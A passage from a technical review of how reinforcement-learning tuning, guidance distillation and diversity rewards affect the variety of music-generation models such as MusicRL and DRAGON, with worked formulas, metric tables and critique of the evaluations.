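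The team also trained on each of MusicRL-R's two rewards separately. Training on quality alone raised predicted quality to 4.6 but the MuLan score only to 0.61. Training on prompt fit alone raised the MuLan score to 0.71 and predicted quality to 4.1.

The win rates come from a listening test with 101 prompts, ranging from a Gregorian chant to a bagpipe tune with a punk backing. Each rater heard two models' clips for the same prompt and scored both from 1 to 5 on prompt fit, sound and overall appeal. Three raters judged each pair, giving 303 ratings for every comparison between two models. MusicRL-R won 65% of its comparisons with MusicLM, tied 22.1% and lost 12.9%, which gives a win rate of 83% because win rates exclude ties. MusicRL-RU had win rates of 66% against MusicRL-R and 62% against MusicRL-U. Average ratings rose from 3.07 for MusicLM to 3.54 for both MusicRL-R and MusicRL-U, and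 to 3.82 for MusicRL-RU. These are large improvements, and the team found the differences in preference statistically significant.

### Why the listening test cannot show a collapse

MusicRL reports no diversity measure in its main text or appendices. The appendices contain the list of prompts, more plots of the three rewards, and an argument for collecting feedback from users instead of paid raters. The listening test could not measure diversity because it used only one clip per model for each prompt.

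Suppose the base model produces a good clip half the time and a bad one half the time, and raters always prefer a good clip to a bad one and otherwise call a tie. If tuning removes the bad clips and keeps all the good ones, the tuned model wins 50% of its comparisons with the base model and ties the rest, which is a win rate of 100% excluding ties. A tuned model that returns the same good clip every time would get the same results.

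When some good clips are slightly better than others, the test favours collapse. Let w(y) be the chance that clip y beats a random clip from the base model. For one prompt, the tuned model's expected share of wins is

Σ tuned(y) × w(y)

This is an average of w over the tuned model's outputs, so a model that always returns the clip with the highest w gets the highest possible average.

Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang (2019), in *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation*, made the same point about text. A judge who sees one sentence at a time cannot distinguish a perfect model from one that can produce only a single good sentence. They separated quality from diversity by combining crowd workers' ratings of how typical a sentence is with the probability the model assigns to it. On both scales, 1 means no detectable defect. Human ratings alone would have made lowering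 the sampling temperature from 1 to 0.7 look like a pure improvement. For summaries, the change raised the quality score from 0.58 to 0.92 but lowered the diversity score from 0.95 to 0.34. For dialogue, quality rose from 0.56 to 0.92 and diversity fell from 1.00 to 0.57.

MusicRL and MusicLM were compared at the same sampling temperature, 0.99, which isolates the effect of training. But MusicLM at a lower temperature might also have beaten MusicLM at 0.99. If so, some of MusicRL's advantage could reflect a trade of variety for quality that users can make without tuning, by lowering the temperature.

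The MusicRL team chose that temperature for MusicLM, so it may suit the tuned models less well, and the paper doesn't report rechecking it for them. If tuning did narrow the output, raising the temperature afterwards might not repair it. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tested this on a text model tuned with DPO. At a temperature of 1.4, the model's stories became more varied but contained many non-words.

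The tests could have revealed an extreme collapse across prompts. A model that returned the same track for every prompt would fit few of the 101 prompts, so its ratings and MuLan score would both fall. MusicRL-R improved on both, so it did not collapse in this way. A loss of variety within each prompt would not have lowered either measure.

In text models, most of the loss does occur within prompts. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) studied a summarizer before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They generated 16 summaries for each of 500 posts. Diversity of wording and meaning fell sharply among summaries of the same post, but only slightly across posts. A third measure, based on whether summaries contradict each other, showed no meaningful change, and neither did initial tests on models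 that follow general instructions. The same design could be used for music, although the figures for text cannot be applied to it. Generating 16 clips for each of MusicRL's 101 prompts would have required 1,616 clips per model and no extra raters.

### Does a small KL divergence mean that variety survived?

Cideron and colleagues plotted their rewards against the KL divergence from the starting model. They describe this divergence as a common proxy for how far a model has moved from its starting point, and so for how well it keeps its original capabilities. KL divergence is a poor proxy for variety. Suppose a base model produces four styles with probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The table shows the divergence after several possible changes, in nats (units based on the natural logarithm).

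| Tuned model | KL from base (nats) | Entropy (nats) | Effective number of styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0 | 0.94 | 2.56 |
| Produces only the common style | 0.36 | 0 | 1 |
| Produces all four equally often | 0.43 | 1.39 | 4 |
| Swaps the common style with a rare one | 1.17 | 0.94 | 2.56 |
| Produces only one of the rare styles | 2.30 | 0 | 1 |

Total collapse onto the common style costs less than making the styles equally common, and less than a third as much as a swap that loses no variety at all. An identity in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* explains why:

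KL(tuned ‖ base) = −Σ tuned(y) log base(y) − entropy of the tuned model

The first term, the cross-entropy, is small when the base model assigns high probability to the tuned model's outputs. Collapse onto the common style removes 0.94 nats of entropy, which raises the divergence by the same amount. But it also makes the outputs more typical of the base model, which lowers the divergence by 0.58 nats. The divergence therefore rises by only 0.36 nats, which understates the loss of variety. Slocum and colleagues propose weighting the two terms separately, so that developers can protect variety without also pushing the tuned model toward the base model's most common outputs.

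A small divergence rules out collapse onto a single recording. Any exact recording is a sequence of many tokens, and the base model gives it a minute probability, so such a collapse would cause a very large divergence. Losing whole styles can cause a much smaller one. If the tuned model keeps only a group of clips that has probability p under the base model, without changing their relative probabilities, the divergence is log(1/p), however long the clips are. Keeping only one of ten equally common styles gives a divergence of 2.3 nats. At 10 nats, the tuned model could be confined to a group that the base model would produce about once in 22,000 clips. The divergence plotted for MusicRL-RU also leaves out the first stage of tuning.

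A stronger penalty does not reliably preserve variety either. When Kirk and colleagues raised the penalty's weight from 0.01 to 1, their summarizer's outputs for each prompt became less varied and generally worse. But in *SuperHF* (2023), a strong penalty kept a text model's responses almost as varied as before, with a small loss of reward, and *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) found that a stronger penalty increased diversity. These results may conflict because the starting models differed in quality. The theoretical analysis in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) found that the penalty preserves diversity if the base model is already reasonably capable, though it lowers training accuracy somewhat. The variety of MusicRL's clips therefore has to be measured directly, and can't be inferred from the use of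 a penalty or the size of the divergence.

### What the over-optimization checks could catch

The MusicRL team looked for over-optimization, in which a model keeps gaining on its reward while it gets worse by other standards. After 10,000 steps of training on predicted quality alone, the clips' user-preference scores began to fall. Training too long on user preference made the MuLan score fall drastically. User preference was the quickest reward to over-optimize, after fewer than 2,000 steps, while the other rewards took around 10,000 steps to optimize. The team suspects that this difference is why tuning in two stages worked better than training on all three rewards at once.

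Cideron and colleagues chose which version of each model to keep by inspecting the scores and listening to the output. Comparing rewards can reveal damage that lowers at least one of them, but each of the three rewards scores a single clip, so a model could produce fewer kinds of equally good music without lowering any of them. The listeners might have noticed repetition if they played several clips for the same prompt, but the paper does not mention such a check.

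### Which variety is worth keeping?

Cideron and colleagues have a partial answer to this criticism, since they want variety in melody and performance but not in musicality or prompt fit. On this view, a drop in an overall diversity score would not in itself be a fault. Better prompt fit alone could cause a sizeable drop. If clips were otherwise unrelated, raising their similarity to the prompt from 0.58 to 0.71 would cut the mean distance between them in MuLan's space from about 0.66 to 0.50.

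This is a good reason not to demand that tuning preserve all variety. It does not show that tuning preserved the right kind, because the team did not measure variety in melody or performance. Quality is also hard to separate from style. One of the 101 test prompts asks for the crackle and hiss of a gramophone record, but the quality predictor is meant to distinguish professional recordings from clips with artifacts. A model tuned on the predictor's scores could learn to avoid lo-fi sounds even where they belong. The paper does not break down its results by style, so it is unknown whether MusicRL does this.

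The argument is stronger for MusicRL-R, whose rewards target prompt fit and quality, than for the two models tuned on user preference. Users preferred the clip with the higher MuLan score in only 51.6% of pairs, and the clip with the higher quality score in 53.3%. The reward model's accuracy also fell from 60% to 56% when it was given only three to five seconds of audio, which should be enough to judge sound quality. Cideron and colleagues conclude that users respond to musical elements beyond prompt fit and quality. The user-preference reward may therefore affect melody and performance, where the team wants variety to remain.

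It also acts on matters of taste, where tuning can turn a modest majority into near-uniformity. Slocum and colleagues derive the effect for two outputs when a share p of people prefers the first. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the difference in reward is log[p / (1 − p)], so the optimum multiplies the odds of the first output by

[p / (1 − p)]^(1/β)

Suppose MusicLM answers a request for workout music with technopop half the time and a guitar solo half the time, and 60% of users prefer the technopop. With β at 0.1, tuning multiplies the odds of technopop by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, so the tuned model plays it 98% of the time. The 40% who prefer the guitar would rarely hear it, even though nothing was wrong with the guitar clips. MusicRL's β is unknown and its training stopped early, so the actual shift may have been much smaller.

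## Does distilling guidance into a model reduce variety, and can a diversity reward restore it?

Some of the Google DeepMind researchers behind MusicRL studied variety again in *Diversity-Rewarded CFG Distillation*, this time by generating several clips for each prompt and measuring how much they differed. They trained MusicRL-R to imitate its own guided output and added a reward for making two clips for the same prompt different. Cideron and colleagues found that imitation alone cut the average distance between clips for one prompt by about 30%, and that adding the reward could raise it above its starting level. The loss is well supported, but the gain is harder to interpret because the team measured it with the same score it used as the reward.

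### Copying the guided model

Guidance doubles the computation needed for generation because the network runs twice for every token. Distillation trains a "student" network to produce the guided probabilities in a single run. The "teacher" is MusicRL-R with a guidance factor of 3 and the negative prompt "Bad audio quality.", and it supplies the target probabilities for each next token. The student starts as a copy of MusicRL-R, so it only has to learn the effect of guidance.

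The student could train on clips generated by the teacher. It would then practise only on the teacher's openings, whereas in use it has to continue from its own, which may be worse. Cideron and colleagues instead let the student generate the training clips and compared the two sets of probabilities at every token. Training maximizes

Q = −(average of Σ KL(student ‖ teacher), summed over the tokens of a clip)

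where the average runs over prompts and the student's own clips. Averaged in this way, the token-by-token divergences add up to the KL divergence between the two models' distributions over whole clips.

The order of the two models in the divergence affects variety. Suppose that, for a given prompt, the teacher generates guitar music 90% of the time and sitar music 10% of the time. A student that generates only guitar music, but otherwise copies the teacher, has a divergence of log(1/0.9), or about 0.11 nats. Dropping the sitar adds little to the divergence, while using an instrument that the teacher never uses would make it extremely large. The student could therefore end up less varied than its teacher, but only measurement can show whether it did.

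### A reward for pairs of clips

The diversity reward for two clips, r(y₁, y₂), is the cosine distance between their vectors. The vectors come from an embedding model that the team trained to recognize excerpts of the same recording. Let D be the average of this reward over prompts and over pairs of clips that the student generates independently for the same prompt. The full objective is

Q + β × D

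In this formula β weights the diversity reward, whereas in the earlier formulas it weighted the penalty for moving away from the base model. Dividing the objective by β gives D − KL/β, which is KL-regularized tuning with the guided model as the reference. A larger β therefore weakens the penalty that keeps the student close to the guided model. The team trained models with β at 0, 5, 10 and 15, raising it gradually over the first 1,000 steps.

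To increase D, the training algorithm needs its gradient, the direction in which to change the weights. For one prompt,

D = Σ p(y₁) p(y₂) r(y₁, y₂), summed over all possible pairs

where p is the student's probability of a clip. The product rule gives one term for the change in p(y₁) and another for the change in p(y₂). The two terms are equal, because the distance from y₁ to y₂ is the same as the distance from y₂ to y₁. Replacing ∇p with p ∇log p then turns the sum into an average over generated clips:

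∇D = 2 × average of r(y₁, y₂) ∇log p(y₁)

The algorithm can estimate this by generating two clips, computing the distance between them, and changing the probability of each in proportion to that distance. The paper's main text leaves out the factor of 2, which has the same effect as halving β.

The diversity reward requires at least two clips because it measures the distance between them. The algorithm, a variant of REINFORCE, subtracts a baseline from this reward. With a baseline of 0.4, an update makes both clips less likely if their distance is 0.1 and more likely if it is 0.8. A single update doesn't distinguish the unusual clip from the common one, but over many updates unusual clips get a higher average reward. For example, if the distance is 0 between clips with the same instrument and 1 between clips with different instruments, then while the student still generates guitar 90% of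 the time, a sitar clip gets an average reward of 0.9 and a guitar clip gets 0.1.

A clip's reward therefore falls as that kind of clip becomes more common. MusicRL's rewards had no such brake, since they scored each clip by itself. Setting the derivative of the objective to zero, as for ordinary reward tuning, gives a condition that the best student has to meet:

student(y) ∝ teacher(y) × exp(2β × average distance from y to the student's clips)

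The student appears on both sides of the equation, so the equation has to be solved numerically. In the guitar example, the share of guitar music falls from 90% to about 76% when β is 1 and to about 59% when β is 5, but never below half, however large β is.

With the batch size fixed at 128, Cideron and colleagues tried comparing two, four or eight clips per prompt. Comparing two gave the highest diversity, and quality was about the same in all three cases.

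### What happened to variety

Cideron and colleagues report that MusicRL-R's within-prompt diversity fell from about 0.5 without guidance to about 0.3 at a guidance factor of 7. It was about 0.37 at a factor of 3, which gave the best quality. The diversity of a student trained without the diversity reward (β = 0) reached that level within 1,000 steps.

The team defined quality as five times the MuLan score for prompt fit plus the score from MusicRL's model of user preferences. The weight of five makes the two parts vary by similar amounts. The paper plots the scores on axes that run up to about 4.6 but does not tabulate them. Quality rose during training at every value of β, and with β at 0 it matched the guided teacher's. Larger values of β gave lower quality. With β at 10 or 15, diversity rose above MusicRL-R's and towards the average distance between two MusicRL-R clips for different prompts,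 which the paper plots as a reference line.

The conference version adds a table of diversity for eight clips per prompt, using the 101 prompts from the paper's listening test of quality. It also reports FAD, with MusicCaps as the reference set.

| Model | Mean distance within prompts | Vendi score (at most 8) | FAD with VGGish (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MusicRL-R without guidance | 0.46 | 2.40 | 3.76 |
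| MusicRL-R with guidance | 0.32 | 1.93 | 4.37 |
| Student, β = 0 | 0.32 | 1.95 | 4.36 |
| Student, β = 15 | 0.60 | 2.91 | 6.44 |
| Average of the two students' weights | 0.44 | 2.35 | 4.99 |

The distances in the table, 0.46 and 0.32, are a little lower than the 0.5 and 0.37 given elsewhere in the paper, possibly because the table's average includes each clip's similarity of 1 to itself. With eight clips, that would lower every distance by an eighth, and correcting for it gives 0.53 and 0.37.

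The diversity of the student with β at 0 is 30% lower than MusicRL-R's and practically the same as the guided teacher's. Distillation thus copied the loss caused by guidance without adding to it. The table has no standard errors, but so large a drop is unlikely to be due to chance. Even if the change had a standard deviation of 0.2 across prompts, the standard error over 101 prompts would be 0.02, a seventh of the drop.

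Compared with MusicRL-R run without guidance, the student loses almost a third of the distance. A developer who already uses guidance loses nothing by switching to the student and saves half the computation. Lost variety is harder to recover with the student, though. A user of the original model can turn guidance off, but changing the student's temperature or guidance factor did not significantly improve either quality or diversity.

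Some of the lost variety may have been unwelcome. The negative prompt steers the model away from poor sound, so the teacher tends to produce clean audio whether or not the prompt calls for it. Part of the drop in distance may come from the removal of varied distortion. As the team strengthened guidance with this negative prompt, the user-preference score rose but the MuLan score fell, so the clips did not become more alike simply by following the prompt more closely, which is the usual account of guidance. Cideron and colleagues also noticed that guidance made the guitars very similar from one clip to the next for the prompt "Rock song.", so the lost variety was not only in distortion.

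### How much of the gain is real?

The measured loss of diversity is stronger evidence than the measured gain, because the diversity score had no role in training when β was 0 but was the training reward when β was 15. With that reward, the student could have learned to raise the score without a matching increase in variety. Distillation training used neither part of the quality score, although the MuLan score had already been a reward for MusicRL-R at the earlier stage.

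The reward also has a weakness that does not depend on the choice of embedding model. If every vector has length 1, the average distance between two independent clips is

D = 1 − |average vector|²

This reaches 1 whenever the vectors cancel out. A model that produces only two clips, equally often and with opposite vectors, would get the same reward as a model that produces endless unrelated clips, although their Vendi scores would differ.

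The published Vendi scores rank the five models in the same order as the average distance, but they are not an independent check, because the team computed both from the same table of similarities. The Vendi scores do, however, also reflect how the clips are spread. If all eight clips from the student with β at 15 had been equally far apart, at a distance of 0.60, their Vendi score would have been about 5.5. The reported score is 2.91, so if the team used the standard formula, the clips must fall into a few groups or differ along only a few directions of the embedding space. They are therefore much less varied than an average distance of 0.60 might suggest. MusicRL-R shows the same pattern, with a score of 2.40 instead of about 4.3, so the pattern did not start with the diversity reward.

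The appendices contain one other automatic measure of variety, the entropy of the model's choice at each token. It shows no recovery, since the student with β at 15 had an entropy as low as that of the guided model. Both results can be right. A model that chooses randomly between jazz and techno at the start, and is nearly certain about every token after that, has a tiny average entropy per token but can produce very different clips. If the team measured entropy on each model's own clips, then the total over a clip is the entropy of the model's whole range of recordings. In that case, the student spreads its probability over fewer recordings than MusicRL-R does, but those recordings are further apart. Cideron and colleagues consider the embedding distance the better measure, partly because it agreed better with their listeners' judgments. Many of the lost recordings may have differed only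 in details that nobody would notice.

FAD also worsened as diversity rose, from 4.36 with β at 0 to 6.44 with β at 15, although the text of the appendix describes it as decreasing. The order is the same with CLAP embeddings instead of VGGish. If the reward had simply restored the variety of MusicRL-R, FAD would probably have moved back towards 3.76. The new clips may instead vary in ways that human-made music does not, or they may sound worse, and FAD cannot distinguish between these explanations. Cideron and colleagues doubt FAD here because unguided MusicRL-R scores better on it, whereas their listeners preferred the guided version. Variety could explain part of that disagreement, because FAD penalizes a narrower spread, which a rater who hears one clip from each model cannot notice.

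Some of the extra distance probably comes from clips following the prompt less closely. As β rose, the MuLan score fell while the user-preference score stayed nearly constant, and the paper concludes that the method gains diversity by reducing adherence to the text. For prompts such as "Opera singer", the student with β at 0 gave conventional answers, while the one with β at 15 sometimes added unexpected instruments such as drums. The reference line should therefore not serve as a target, since a model that reached it would produce two "Opera singer" clips as different from each other as clips for two unrelated prompts.

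People can reasonably disagree about whether that is a drawback. A composer looking for ideas might welcome the drums, but some of the new variety fails the standard that Cideron and colleagues set in MusicRL, that prompt fit should stay high. The size of the loss also depends on the weights in the quality score. A fall of 0.04 in the MuLan score lowers the total by 0.2, and a developer who cares more about prompt fit would give that fall more weight.

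The loss of prompt fit does not show up in the CLAP scores. All five models averaged 0.52 or 0.53, with a standard deviation of 0.11. CLAP may be less sensitive than MuLan to what changed. The team could also have measured variety directly, in a space that the reward did not use, by computing the distances between the CLAP embeddings of each prompt's eight clips, but the paper reports only how well each clip matched its prompt.

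The distillation term at least limits how far the student model can go to increase its diversity reward. When Bai and colleagues later trained a music generator on a Vendi reward alone, its aesthetic quality fell.

### Averaging the weights of two students

A developer who wants a different balance between quality and diversity would normally have to train another student with a new β. Cideron and colleagues found a cheaper way. They took the students with β at 0 and 15 and averaged each weight in one network with the corresponding weight in the other:

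merged weight = (1 − λ) × weight with β at 0 + λ × weight with β at 15

Setting λ = 0 gives the first student, and λ = 1 gives the second. The averaged model is one network of the usual size, so generation takes no more compute than before, and the developer can choose λ after training. Averaging works here because both students started from the same weights. Networks tuned from a shared starting point can often be combined this way, although researchers do not fully understand why.

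Picking one of the two students at random for each request would give a quality on the straight line between theirs. The merged networks scored above that line in quality, while their diversity stayed close to it. At λ = 0.5, diversity was 0.44, compared with a midpoint of 0.46 between the students. Guidance had reduced diversity by 0.14, and the merged model recovered 0.12 of that, or about 86%. The remaining gap to unguided MusicRL-R is small enough to be chance.

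The merged models also had a better balance than students trained directly with β at 5 or 10. An equal average of all four students did slightly better still, but it takes four training runs instead of two.

The team compared these models with two adjustments a user can make without any training, which were varying the guidance factor of MusicRL-R from 1 to 7 and, separately, varying its temperature. For the settings they tried, the students trained with a diversity reward gave more diversity at the same quality, or higher quality at the same diversity. The comparison is not quite fair, because those students were trained to raise one of the two scores it uses, while changing the temperature does not target that score.

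One of the merged models avoids this problem. It averages the student with β at 0 and MusicRL-R itself, neither of which was trained on the diversity reward, and it still had a better trade-off than MusicRL-R with guidance. It needs only one training run and no embedding model during training. Averaging alone therefore accounts for some of the improvement, and this is the paper's clearest evidence from automatic metrics that a developer can keep much of the benefit of guidance while losing less variety. The diversity reward is still useful for getting more variety than MusicRL-R has, which averaging with that model is unlikely to achieve.

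### The missing comparison with MusicLM

The abstract says the experiments use MusicLM, but the paper's "base" model is MusicRL-R, a version of MusicLM already tuned with reinforcement learning for prompt fit and sound quality. The paper compares guidance, distillation and the diversity reward with MusicRL-R, but never compares MusicRL-R with MusicLM before that tuning.

Without a MusicLM score on the same test, the published results don't show how the variety of the student with β at 15 compares with MusicLM's. If MusicLM would have scored 0.60, then reinforcement learning removed 0.14, as much as guidance did afterwards, and the student with β at 15 only returned to MusicLM's level. The total loss from MusicLM to the student with β at 0 would then be 47%, not 30%. If MusicLM would have scored 0.46, then reinforcement learning removed no variety by this measure, and the student with β at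 15 is more varied than any earlier model in the series.

The missing test would be small. The team had MusicLM, the 101 prompts and the embedding model, and would have needed to generate 808 clips, eight per prompt, at the same temperature of 0.99 and without guidance. A positive result for MusicRL-R would matter beyond this paper because its reinforcement learning used rewards for prompt fit and quality, the kind many developers now use.

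## What happened to variety when DRAGON optimized different rewards?

The study of guidance distillation did not measure MusicLM before its reinforcement learning, but DRAGON compares a different generator before and after tuning. Bai and colleagues, at Berkeley and Adobe Research, tuned one diffusion model separately on 20 rewards and computed the Vendi score of the base model and every tuned version. Tuning lowered the Vendi score by 8% to 42% for nine of the ten rewards that score songs one at a time. For the eight rewards that compare a whole set of songs with a reference set, it changed the Vendi score by −11% to +7%. These figures measure only variety across prompts.

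### Sorting clips into a better and a worse set

The base model produces 32-second clips and was trained on 3,600 hours of instrumental music licensed by Adobe. At each training step, the current model generates two clips for each of 40 prompts, starting from different noise, which gives two batches of 40 clips. About one time in ten, the base model generates the clips instead, which helps keep quality near its starting level.

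If the reward scores individual clips, the algorithm compares the two clips for each prompt and puts the higher-scoring one in the "better" set and the other in the "worse" set. A reward such as the Vendi score gives one number for a whole set, so no clip has a score of its own. There are 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion, ways to choose one clip from each of 40 pairs, and Bai and colleagues consider an exact calculation of each clip's contribution impractical during training. They use a greedy search instead:

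1. Compute the reward of both batches. The batch with the higher reward becomes the better set, and the other becomes the worse set.
2. Exchange the two clips for the first prompt and recompute the reward of the better set.
3. Keep the exchange if the reward rose, and undo it otherwise.
4. Do the same for every other prompt, once each.

Suppose there are three prompts and the reward is the Vendi score. The first batch contains guitar, guitar and drums, and the second contains three piano clips. Clips are identical if they share an instrument and completely dissimilar otherwise. The first batch scores 1.89 and the second scores 1, so the first becomes the better set. Swapping the clips for the first prompt changes the better set to piano, guitar and drums, which raises its score to 3. Either remaining swap would add a second piano clip and lower the score to 1.89, so the algorithm rejects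 both. The better set ends up with one piano clip and the worse set with two identical ones. A reward that scored each clip separately could not separate the piano clips, because it would give all three the same score.

The algorithm then trains the model towards the better set and away from the worse one. For each clip x, it adds noise and lets both the base model and the tuned model try to remove it. The quantity

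A = |x − base model's result|² − |x − tuned model's result|²

is positive when the tuned model reconstructs the clip more accurately than the base model does. Training raises A for clips in the better set and lowers it for clips in the worse set. It can do so with the DPO loss for diffusion models or with a related loss called KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimization), which compares each clip's A with a batch average instead of with its partner's. Both losses need only the division into two sets. The reward function can therefore be any calculation that ranks one set above another, even if nobody can compute its gradient.

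Bai and colleagues write that DRAGON can directly improve the Vendi score only because it works on distributions, but earlier work also rewarded sets of outputs. *Training Diffusion Models Towards Diverse Image Generation with Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a reward for how well a set of generated images covers a reference set, and the Google DeepMind team had already rewarded pairs of music clips. DRAGON's contribution is a single procedure for many kinds of reward, which makes their effects on variety easier to compare.

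### Vendi scores after tuning

One reward is the CLAP score, which measures how well the music fits the prompt. Another is a predicted aesthetics score, from a model the team trained on 2,301 ratings of 1,676 clips, nearly all of them generated. A score of 0 is about the average rating in those data. Sixteen rewards use FAD, the distance between the embedding distributions of generated and reference music. Eight compute it for each song and eight for a whole set. The last two are the Vendi score and a combination of Vendi and aesthetics.

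The table uses the appendix values for all 2,185 test clips. Every tuned model in it used the KTO loss.

| Reward | Vendi score | Change from base | Mean aesthetics score | Mean CLAP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 12.23 | – | 0.19 | 0.300 |
| Aesthetics | 10.78 | −12% | 0.62 | 0.304 |
| CLAP score | 9.51 | −22% | 0.42 | 0.317 |
| Per-song FAD (average of 8 models) | 9.99 | −18% | 0.29 | 0.303 |
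| Dataset FAD (average of 8 models) | 12.01 | −2% | 0.23 | 0.304 |
| Vendi | 17.23 | +41% | −0.33 | 0.142 |
| Aesthetics and Vendi, alternating | 13.62 | +11% | 0.22 | 0.285 |

The main text reports average losses of 17.7% for per-song FAD and 3.2% for dataset FAD, while the appendix values give 18.4% and 1.8%. The difference does not affect the conclusion. The missing division in the paper's Vendi formula is only a misprint, because 2,185 clips could not score close to 12 without the division.

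The loss function also affected variety. With the aesthetics reward, the Vendi score fell by 21%, to 9.65, under the DPO loss, compared with 12% under the KTO loss. The mean aesthetics scores were nearly the same, at 0.64 with DPO and 0.62 with KTO.

The CLAP reward reduced variety across prompts, which is surprising because songs that fit their own prompts more closely should differ more from songs written for other prompts. The likely reason for the drop is that descriptions of music share something in CLAP's embedding space, so a song can raise its score by moving towards the typical description. Results in the appendix support this explanation. Tuning on the CLAP score reduced the average per-song FAD to the full set of Adobe's captions from 1.58 to 1.49, and tuning on that distance directly reduced it only slightly further, to 1.48. The two models also had similar Vendi scores, 9.51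 and 9.27.

Sound quality can also affect the Vendi score. When the team generated music from the untuned base model in 10 denoising steps instead of 40, the Vendi score fell from 12.23 to 8.70 and the mean aesthetics score from 0.19 to −0.48. That is a larger loss of measured variety than most of the rewards caused. Using fewer steps may give many clips the same defects, which would make their embeddings more alike.

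### Why per-song FAD narrows the output

DRAGON computes per-song FAD by cutting a song into short chunks, embedding each chunk, and comparing the mean and covariance of those embeddings with the same statistics for a reference set. Dataset FAD makes this comparison once for a whole set of songs.

Suppose the embedding has a single dimension, the reference music has mean 0 and variance 1, and each song is a single point x. A single point has no spread, so its per-song FAD is

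(x − 0)² + (0 − 1)² = x² + 1

A song gets the best possible per-song FAD, 1, when it sits exactly at 0. If every song does so, the set has mean 0 and no spread, and its dataset FAD is also 1. If the songs are instead spread out like the reference music, the dataset FAD is 0, but the average per-song FAD rises to 2, because the average of x² is 1. Lower FAD is better, so the collapsed set scores better than the varied one on per-song FAD but worse on dataset FAD.

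Real songs have some internal variety, so let the chunks of every song have standard deviation s, and let the songs' own means average 0 with variance v. Then

average per-song FAD = v + (s − 1)²

dataset FAD = (√(v + s²) − 1)²

In the first formula, the variance between songs, v, only adds to the average per-song FAD. With s at 0.6, songs that together match the reference have v = 0.64, a dataset FAD of 0 and an average per-song FAD of 0.80. Making all the songs alike lowers the average per-song FAD to 0.16 but raises the dataset FAD to 0.16.

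These formulas also show that a good dataset FAD does not guarantee variety between songs. If v is 0 and s is 1, both distances are zero, so a model could get a perfect score by producing the same medley every time, as long as the medley ranges as widely as the whole reference set. This assumes that dataset FAD pools the chunks of all songs, as is usual. In practice, it would be hard to fit that much range into 32 seconds.

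Other rewards that score songs one at a time create the same pressure when they favor a certain kind of song regardless of what else the model produces. The abstract of *Optimizing Visual Generative Models via Distribution-wise Rewards* describes the same mechanism in image generators, where samples scored separately all move in the same direction. It proposes rewarding distributions of samples to counter this.

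### Comparing models tuned towards the same reference

The averages alone do not prove that the type of reward made the difference. The models tuned on dataset FAD improved in aesthetics by only 0.23 on average, compared with 0.29, so they may have kept their variety partly because they changed less. The eight references allow a closer comparison because the team used each one for both kinds of FAD. The embeddings came from either CLAP or the diffusion model's own audio compressor, a variational autoencoder (VAE). Song Describer is a public collection of captioned music, from which the team used only pieces without vocals.

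| Embedding and reference | Vendi, per-song FAD | Vendi, dataset FAD | Aesthetics, per-song FAD | Aesthetics, dataset FAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE, Adobe music | 7.06 | 11.67 | 0.56 | 0.20 |
| VAE, Song Describer music | 12.60 | 12.55 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| CLAP, Adobe music | 8.87 | 11.39 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| CLAP, Song Describer music | 11.20 | 10.94 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| CLAP, Adobe captions | 9.27 | 12.48 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
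| CLAP, Song Describer captions | 10.72 | 12.33 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| CLAP, prompts written by people | 10.09 | 13.04 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| CLAP, prompts written by a language model | 10.08 | 11.67 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

Dataset FAD preserved more variety with six of the eight references, and the other two differences are small. In the last row, both models ended with the same mean aesthetics score, but the per-song reward lowered the Vendi score by 18% and the dataset reward lowered it by 5%. With the prompts written by people, the dataset reward did better on both measures. A smaller gain in aesthetics therefore cannot explain the whole difference in variety.

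For the six per-song rewards that used CLAP, larger improvements in the reward generally came with larger losses of variety. The smallest improvement, a 1.7% reduction in FAD, came with an 8% loss of Vendi, and the largest, an 8.4% reduction, came with a 28% loss. Models tuned on dataset FAD show no such pattern. The one-dimensional example predicts this difference because only the per-song reward penalizes differences between songs.

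Music can improve without losing variety, as it did in the model tuned on dataset FAD with Adobe's captions. That model's Vendi score was 2% above the base model's, its aesthetics gain was about half that of the model tuned on aesthetics directly, and its CLAP score rose from 0.300 to 0.313. However, the paper reports only one training run for each combination of reward and loss, so differences of a few percent could be chance. The contrast between the two kinds of FAD is more reliable because it recurs across most of the references.

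### Rewarding the Vendi score itself

Tuning on Vendi alone raised the score by 40.84% but made the music much worse. The tuned model had a higher predicted aesthetics score than the base model on only 21.1% of prompts, and its mean CLAP score fell by more than half. Its dataset FAD from Adobe's music, computed with VAE embeddings, rose from 7.5 to 39. Bai and colleagues say that the reward distorted the output because the Vendi score contains no information about quality. This is reward hacking, since tuning spread the clips out in CLAP's space but moved them away from both the prompts and human-made music.

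To prevent this, the team chose between the Vendi and aesthetics rewards at random, with equal probability, at each training step. The resulting model scored higher than the base model on both, and the paper describes its music as diverse and of high quality. The gain in aesthetics was very small, though, with the mean score rising from 0.19 to 0.22, compared with 0.62 when aesthetics was the only reward. The model beat the base model on 52.1% of the 2,185 prompts, which is barely distinguishable from a tie because the standard error is about 1.1 percentage points. The CLAP score fell slightly, and the FAD from Adobe's music nearly doubled. Overall, the mixed reward raised Vendi by 11% but barely changed predicted aesthetics, and the music matched human-made music less closely.

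The model tuned on dataset FAD with prompts written by people had nearly as much variety as the model tuned with a diversity reward (Vendi scores of 13.04 and 13.62). It also did better on aesthetics (0.26 and 0.22), CLAP score (0.307 and 0.285) and FAD from Adobe's music with VAE embeddings (8.2 and 14.3, where lower is better). Matching a varied reference set may therefore be a safer way to preserve variety than rewarding distance between clips. A developer could also randomly select the Vendi reward less often, for example in one step out of five, but the paper tests only an equal mix.

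The appendix contains a second version of the Vendi score, averaged over 1,000 random subsets of 40 clips. It treats each chunk of a clip separately instead of averaging the chunks first, so it also measures variety within a clip. The results go in the same direction under both versions, but the gains are smaller under the second. Tuning on Vendi alone raised the score by 26% instead of 41%, and the mixed reward raised it by 5% instead of 11%. The aesthetics reward lowered it by 14%, a slightly larger loss than under the first version.

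### What the Vendi results leave open

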